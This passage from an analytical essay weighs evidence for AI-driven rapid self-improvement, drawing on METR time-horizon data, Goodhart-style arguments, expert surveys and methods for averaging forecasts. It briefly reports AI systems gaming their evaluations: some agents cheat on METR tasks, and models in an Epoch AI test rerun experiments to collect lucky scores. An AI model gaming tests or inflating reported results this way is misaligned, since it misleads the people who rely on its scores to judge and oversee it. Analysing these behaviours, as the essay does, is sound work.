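METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, covers many companies and goes back to models from 2019. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a system is expected to succeed half the time. The system itself often finishes much sooner than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours. METR times people on over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and security, records which ones the AI completes, and fits a curve to the results.

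The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, according to the estimate Tadepalli used to model the returns to research. *METR Time Horizons*, a post subtitled "Now 10x/Year", gives a doubling time of four months for 2024 and 2025 and three months for 2025 alone, compared with about seven months in earlier years. Its author guessed that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

The drop from seven months to four is a 1.75-fold acceleration, nearly as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. The drop began in 2024, when AI could do very little AI research, and the post attributes part of it to a new way of training models. Progress can evidently speed up this much without feedback from AI, which is a good reason to be cautious about the 80 percent.

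The shape of the curve matters more for B than its steepness. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape with a vertical asymptote. This is evidence against strong feedback before 2025, but the data end before AI was helping much with AI research.

The newest systems have become hard to measure. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow from 16 hours to 100 in less than a year. Estimates also depend on how one counts attempts in which the system cheated. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) gives that model a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the method. The highest estimate is more than four doublings above the lowest.

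METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work because they come with clear instructions and an automatic check. Agents do worse when people judge the whole result. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed an automatic test.

### Getting better at the test

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed argues that automating AI research will not necessarily produce general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. An automated research programme needs targets to decide which changes to keep.

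A simple model illustrates how test scores could overstate progress. It assumes that each change to an AI system affects both its general ability and how well it suits the test, that these effects are unrelated and equally variable, and that the test score is their sum. If the programme keeps the changes with the highest scores, on average only half of the measured gain will be general ability. That share falls further as real improvements become harder to find while tricks that only raise the score remain easy. The AI models in Epoch AI's test did something similar when they reran experiments to collect lucky scores.

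The best reply is that partial gains can still compound. If half of every measured doubling is real, ten measured doublings bring five real ones, a 32-fold improvement. People can also replace a test once it stops being useful. Progress hasn't been confined to what the companies measured most closely, since METR has found similar exponential trends in fields outside its usual tasks, though the horizons vary widely. If AI became superb at research on measurable problems, its makers could have it work on the abilities it lacked, such as learning from less data.

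That last step only works if someone can tell whether the new research has succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues found this judgement missing, so for now Reed's conclusion is a good reason to think the strong version of B much less likely than the middle one. It is a weaker argument against the weak and middle versions, which fixed tests can settle. It would become much weaker overall if agents began to pass open-ended evaluations as often as they now pass coding tests.

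### One jump or a self-sustaining rise

The weak version of B requires two years of progress in twelve months, with a "year of progress" measured at the pace of 2026. That pace already includes Anthropic's doubling, so the weak version would need another doubling, after human-level machines exist and with AI doing most of the research.

Whether a further doubling comes depends on the kind of acceleration. In all three histories below, the year from October 2025 to October 2026 contains 1.9 years of progress at the earlier pace, which is set to 1.

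| What happened | Pace at the start | Pace at the end | Progress in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single lasting jump | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 years |
| A jump that fades back to the old pace | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 years |
| A steady percentage rise that continues | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.1 years |

METR's range for the pace in October 2026, from 1.3 to 3, is wide enough to fit all three cases fairly well, so the doubling is only modest evidence for the middle version of B. A year from now, the same index should make them easy to tell apart if its tests are still hard enough.

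Even a continuing rise wouldn't prove that AI progress was sustaining itself. Kwa notes that computing for AI is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, that multiplies the input to research by 1.6 a year (3^0.45), even if AI gets no better at helping. A self-sustaining rise needs returns to research above one without extra chips or staff. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates that the present loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within twelve months, though it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Both views can be right, because METR's finding covers a company whose supply of chips is still growing.

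AI's performance on the tasks it does worst will be a better indicator of whether it is speeding up AI research than its average performance. If AI gets stuck after taking over 70 percent of research work, the remaining 30 percent limits the speed-up to about 3.3-fold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same concern at OpenAI, where hard-to-automate tasks could take up more and more of researchers' time. A forecaster should therefore watch whether people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers. More success at monitoring training runs, which agents already do well, would add little.

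*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies regularly track such things, along with whether human oversight is keeping up. Regular tracking matters because, according to METR, acceleration in capabilities is a lagging measure that shows up only once a finished model has the new abilities. If generations take six months and the pace is rising as in the table's last row, the latest published figure could be well behind the true one. Recording how much research AI completes without help on a fixed set of tasks would give an earlier warning.

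## What experts say, and how much weight to give it

Few people can inspect an AI company's training records or pay for an agent to spend six days on a research project, so most people who want to know the probability of a singularity ask experts. An expert's forecast is evidence, and it has a likelihood ratio like any other observation.

### Sixty years of dates

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045. Of these forecasts, only Good's has clearly turned out wrong. Vinge's has four years left and looks much more plausible than it did in 2010, and it is too early to judge Kurzweil's.

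Even Good's failed prediction is fairly weak evidence against his judgement, because "more probable than not" allows for failure. Suppose he meant 60 percent. If that estimate was right, the prediction had a 40 percent chance of failing. If the true chance of such a machine was only 5 percent, the prediction had a 95 percent chance of failing. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now give about a 30 percent chance that the 60 percent estimate was right.

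*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, notes that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. This can be reasonable, because if human-level AI had a 2.7 percent chance of arriving each year, the median wait would always be 25 years. But a forecaster who keeps giving that answer has learned nothing from the research done in the meantime.

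Experts have also been far too cautious. In the comments under Aaronson's 2023 retraction, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said he hadn't foreseen the boom in generative AI in 2010, 2016 or even 2019. Around 1988, he had predicted with perfect confidence that nothing like YouTube would ever exist, because he didn't realise how much bandwidth could grow. Misha Belkin, who had trusted the learning theory of the time, said the necessary methods might as well have taken 100 or 1,000 years.

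Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said he had been unable to decide for a decade what to make of Kurzweil's predictions. Some seemed to rest on little more than the idea that because some things grow exponentially, others will too. Yet many had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than Norvig's own. Over time Norvig has leaned towards Kurzweil's view.

A good record is most informative about forecasts of the same kind. Kurzweil extends trends, so his successes are a reason to trust trends in computing and, to some extent, his dates for A, human-level machines. They are much weaker evidence about B, because rapid self-improvement would break the trend. The experts' failure to foresee language models also concerns A, because they underestimated how soon machines would match people at many tasks. That doesn't show how quickly those machines can improve themselves.

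Good's forecast was too early and Belkin's too late, which is a reason to widen today's forecasts rather than shift them by a few years. If experts are typically wrong about how long something will take by a factor of three in either direction, an estimate of 12 years should become a range from 4 to 36.

People can also choose the past events that suit their argument. In the comments under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, Aaronson pointed out that anyone can find "no evidence" for a new possibility by counting only very similar past events. People who thought powered flight was impossible knew about birds, but considered them too unlike machines to count. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) cites sixty years without an intelligence explosion as a reason for doubt. For nearly all of that time, no machine could do useful AI research, so most of those years didn't test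 whether such machines would cause an explosion.

### Forecasts of human-level machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate for several years. But their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions, and their skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

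The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as a human costs to employ. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

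The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8, the chance that it does, gives a chance of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one-half in about 2057. This estimate is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Both medians are also a little over 20 years away, close to the old pattern.

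AGI in this sense is harder to achieve than Nielsen's A, which has no limit on cost and doesn't require a machine to beat professionals in every occupation. So the 80 percent is compatible with a p(A) of 0.90 but is a reason not to go much higher.

The question also concerns what the panel will think later, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. If every panelist is sure that 30 percent of the panel will judge progress to have been rapid, their forecast is 30 percent, but they see no chance that most of the panel will judge it that way. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after a reader explained an error involving such a question.

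The panel may also be slow to react to AI progress. Its members forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, at an 80 percent success rate instead of the usual 50. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. One surprise doesn't discredit the panel, but it suggests that its AGI dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

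People who work on AI expect faster progress than the public does. In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In a separate September survey, the public's figure was 44 percent.

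Anthropic staff and the public mostly agree about what AI can do now. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* says that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Nine in ten staff, but only 38 percent of the public, expected this by 2027. TecnoAndroid argues that if access to unreleased models explained the gap, staff would also rate current systems more highly. That is a good point, though staff may have learned more from seeing how quickly models change than from seeing how good the latest one is.

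### Forecasts of the explosion

A Nobel-level discovery is at most a sign of A, and fewer surveys ask about B. The best-known question about B dates from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers that Katja Grace and colleagues received in 2023. They asked researchers to assess the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, progress will speed up, including progress in AI, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median of 299 answers was a 41 to 60 percent chance that the argument is "broadly correct", the same as in 2016 and 2022.

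Someone can agree that feedback could have this effect and still doubt that it will, so this result isn't a 50 percent probability of B. Other survey questions, about what happens after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, come closer to measuring that probability. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and 60 percent within thirty years. Anyone quoting researchers' views on B could therefore report either figure, depending on how much time they allow.

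*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) shows that researchers disagreed widely, so the median near even odds doesn't reflect a consensus. In 2016, 12 percent of researchers gave the argument a more than 80 percent chance of being correct, and 26 percent gave it 20 percent or less. The three bands in between held 17, 21 and 24 percent.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Nine were academics, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 named computing power as a possible limit. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to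 automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field and colleagues didn't collect probabilities, though, and a risk can be severe without being probable. They did ask what would change people's minds, and one doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new way of refining trained models and show that it worked at large scale. Epoch AI later ran a similar test, in which leading models failed to match a recent training method developed by humans.

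Researchers who expect AI to speed up progress disagree about how much. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions interview-based estimates of a twofold to twentyfold rise in pace. A twofold rise, if it lasts a year, is just enough for the weak version of B, while the middle version needs a tenfold rise.

Anthropic's staff also answered a question close to B. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median respondent expected that AI could do 95 percent of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, the other 5 percent could limit the speed-up to 20-fold. The middle version of B is still possible under that limit, but the staff's forecast doesn't imply that it will happen.

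### Fast progress, slow effects

Some experts expect AI to improve quickly but don't expect its effects to grow explosively. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they think how fast society changes will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. This view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The essay counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

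Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait eight years. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask how regulators could speed up testing, for instance by doing some of it in computer simulations. If that halved the testing time, the wait would fall to four years.

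Better benchmark scores can't refute this position, because it doesn't depend on AI reaching a limit. It is mainly a reason to lower p(C|B), where C means a transformed society. Kapoor and colleagues also have doubts about B, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

One reply is that an AI company can speed up its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep systems capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release these systems publicly. If companies do keep them internal, B could happen before most organisations had adopted the previous generation of AI. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects the AI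 of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not an intelligence explosion happens.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against a transformed economy by 2030 but a weak one against C by 2111, the end of Nielsen's hundred years. If B happens in 2040 and society takes thirty years to adapt, C still comes true four decades before that deadline.

In Anthropic's extreme economic scenario, US growth reaches 15 percent a year, which requires both AI that repeatedly improves itself and businesses that adopt it rapidly, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. The company says this isn't a prediction, but IT之家 reports that the median answers from Anthropic's own staff imply growth of 17.1 percent in 2030. Staff may know how fast models are improving, but they have no special knowledge of how fast businesses such as law firms change the way they work, so this number deserves little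 weight.

The views of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are closer to those of Kapoor and colleagues. On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24 percent chance that it would rank with agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The last of these forecasts is the closest to C, though B wouldn't have to be the cause of such an impact.

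### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who study intelligence explosions are more likely than others to expect one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI researchers think an explosion is likely, and 20 percent of them study the question, compared with 2 percent of the other 900. The specialists would then be 20 believers and 18 doubters, so most specialists would hold a view that only a tenth of the field shares. They may still be right, since what they learned may have convinced some of them.

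Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations, although they asked for people who might disagree. If 23 of the 25 accept that recursive self-improvement is possible, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 13 to 99 percent, because the views of the other 157 are unknown.

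Where experts work also affects which views a sample includes. Interviewees at AI companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, while an academic said that raising the subject could get a person derided as a crackpot. A broader sample would reduce this problem, but some of the added answers about B may be first impressions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled machine learning researchers have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

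Money could also affect what people say. El Louadi argues that a financial bubble has inflated claims about superintelligence. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the takeoff towards fully automated AI research is happening. Anthropic gains when people expect a lot from AI, so he might well have written this whether or not a singularity was coming, and his statement is only weak evidence for one.

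But an expert's motive for making an argument doesn't make the argument wrong, and sceptics' claims need checking too. El Louadi supports his case with a chart showing that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. Academics also have incentives to criticise. One professor told Field and colleagues that people in academia who don't criticise come across as not knowing enough.

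People in the industry also disagree. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes the reactions to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Some prominent people in AI safety said it made them feel physically ill. Sceptics, including an employee of OpenAI and one of Google DeepMind, objected that Anthropic had removed too much of the evidence and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Doubts from inside the industry usually deserve extra weight, but these two work for Anthropic's rivals.

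### Averaging opinions that are far apart

Aaronson once combined two estimates of the probability of AI doom, which is a different event from the singularity. His rationalist friends considered about 50 percent sane, and his other friends about 0.1 percent, if they would discuss it at all. He joked that he had rigorously taken the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022, or about 2 percent, so that both sides would sneer at him equally. The arithmetic mean is about 25 percent. Aaronson later explained that his 2 percent covered only the classic scenario of a superintelligence with a trivial goal, such as making paperclips. He gave a much higher probability to catastrophes in which AI plays some part.

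If you take the geometric mean of experts' probabilities of doom, and do the same for no doom, the two results may not add up to 100 percent. For two experts who put the probability of doom at 50 percent and 0.1 percent, the means are √(0.5 × 0.001) = 0.022 for doom and √(0.5 × 0.999) = 0.707 for no doom, which add up to only 73 percent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this. Odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 999 average to about 1 to 32, or 3.1 percent.

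In this table, one group always says 50 percent.

| The other group says | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 25.05% | 3.1% |
| 0.0001% | 25.00005% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes once the lower number is small, because 0.1 percent and 0.0001 percent are almost equally far from 50. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it keeps falling as that number shrinks, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero.

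The arithmetic mean makes sense if one group understands the question, the other doesn't, and nobody knows which is which. If each group is equally likely to be the one that understands, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 25 percent. The weights needn't be equal, but getting Aaronson's 2 percent this way requires giving his rationalist friends only a 4 percent chance of being the group that understands.

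The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense if everyone has the same evidence and makes errors that multiply the odds, so that a person's odds are as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. It also requires people to mean the small numbers they give. Someone who says 0.1 percent just to end the conversation pulls the result down as much as someone who gives the same number after studying the question for years.

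The two rules also give different results when new evidence arrives. Suppose both groups see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of doom. The geometric mean of the odds rises fourfold whether one averages before or after the groups update. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first and then updating gives 57 percent, but updating first and then averaging gives 40 percent. The 40 percent figure is too low for anyone who thinks one group is right and the other wrong, because the evidence should also raise their trust in the group that had considered that evidence more likely.

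Suppose one forecaster gives the middle version of B, ten years of progress in twelve months, a probability of 2 percent, and another gives it 50 percent. The arithmetic mean is 26 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5 percent. Much of the disagreement about B is over which model of research is correct, for example whether extra labour can replace computing power. That favours the arithmetic mean, with more weight on the forecaster whose model fits the measurements better.

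### Experts who read the same things

Neither average accounts for what each expert knows that the others don't. Suppose two people both started at 10 percent, and evidence raised each to 30 percent. If they saw the same evidence, the combined probability should be 30 percent. If they saw independent evidence, the combined probability should be 62 percent, higher than either person's estimate, because both pieces of evidence count.

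AI forecasters rely on much of the same information. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows people who published several forecasts. They tended to move their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, while everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. They were right to react to the same news, but their agreement afterwards isn't independent confirmation of what that news implied.

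According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same measure. If METR's tasks are too tidy to represent real work, both sets of forecasts could be too early.

When the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* forecasts is about as accurate as the average of

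*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth 1.9 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. A researcher who has seen a company's unreleased models and an academic who has watched agents fail at open-ended research can therefore be more useful together than a large panel whose members have all studied the same chart.
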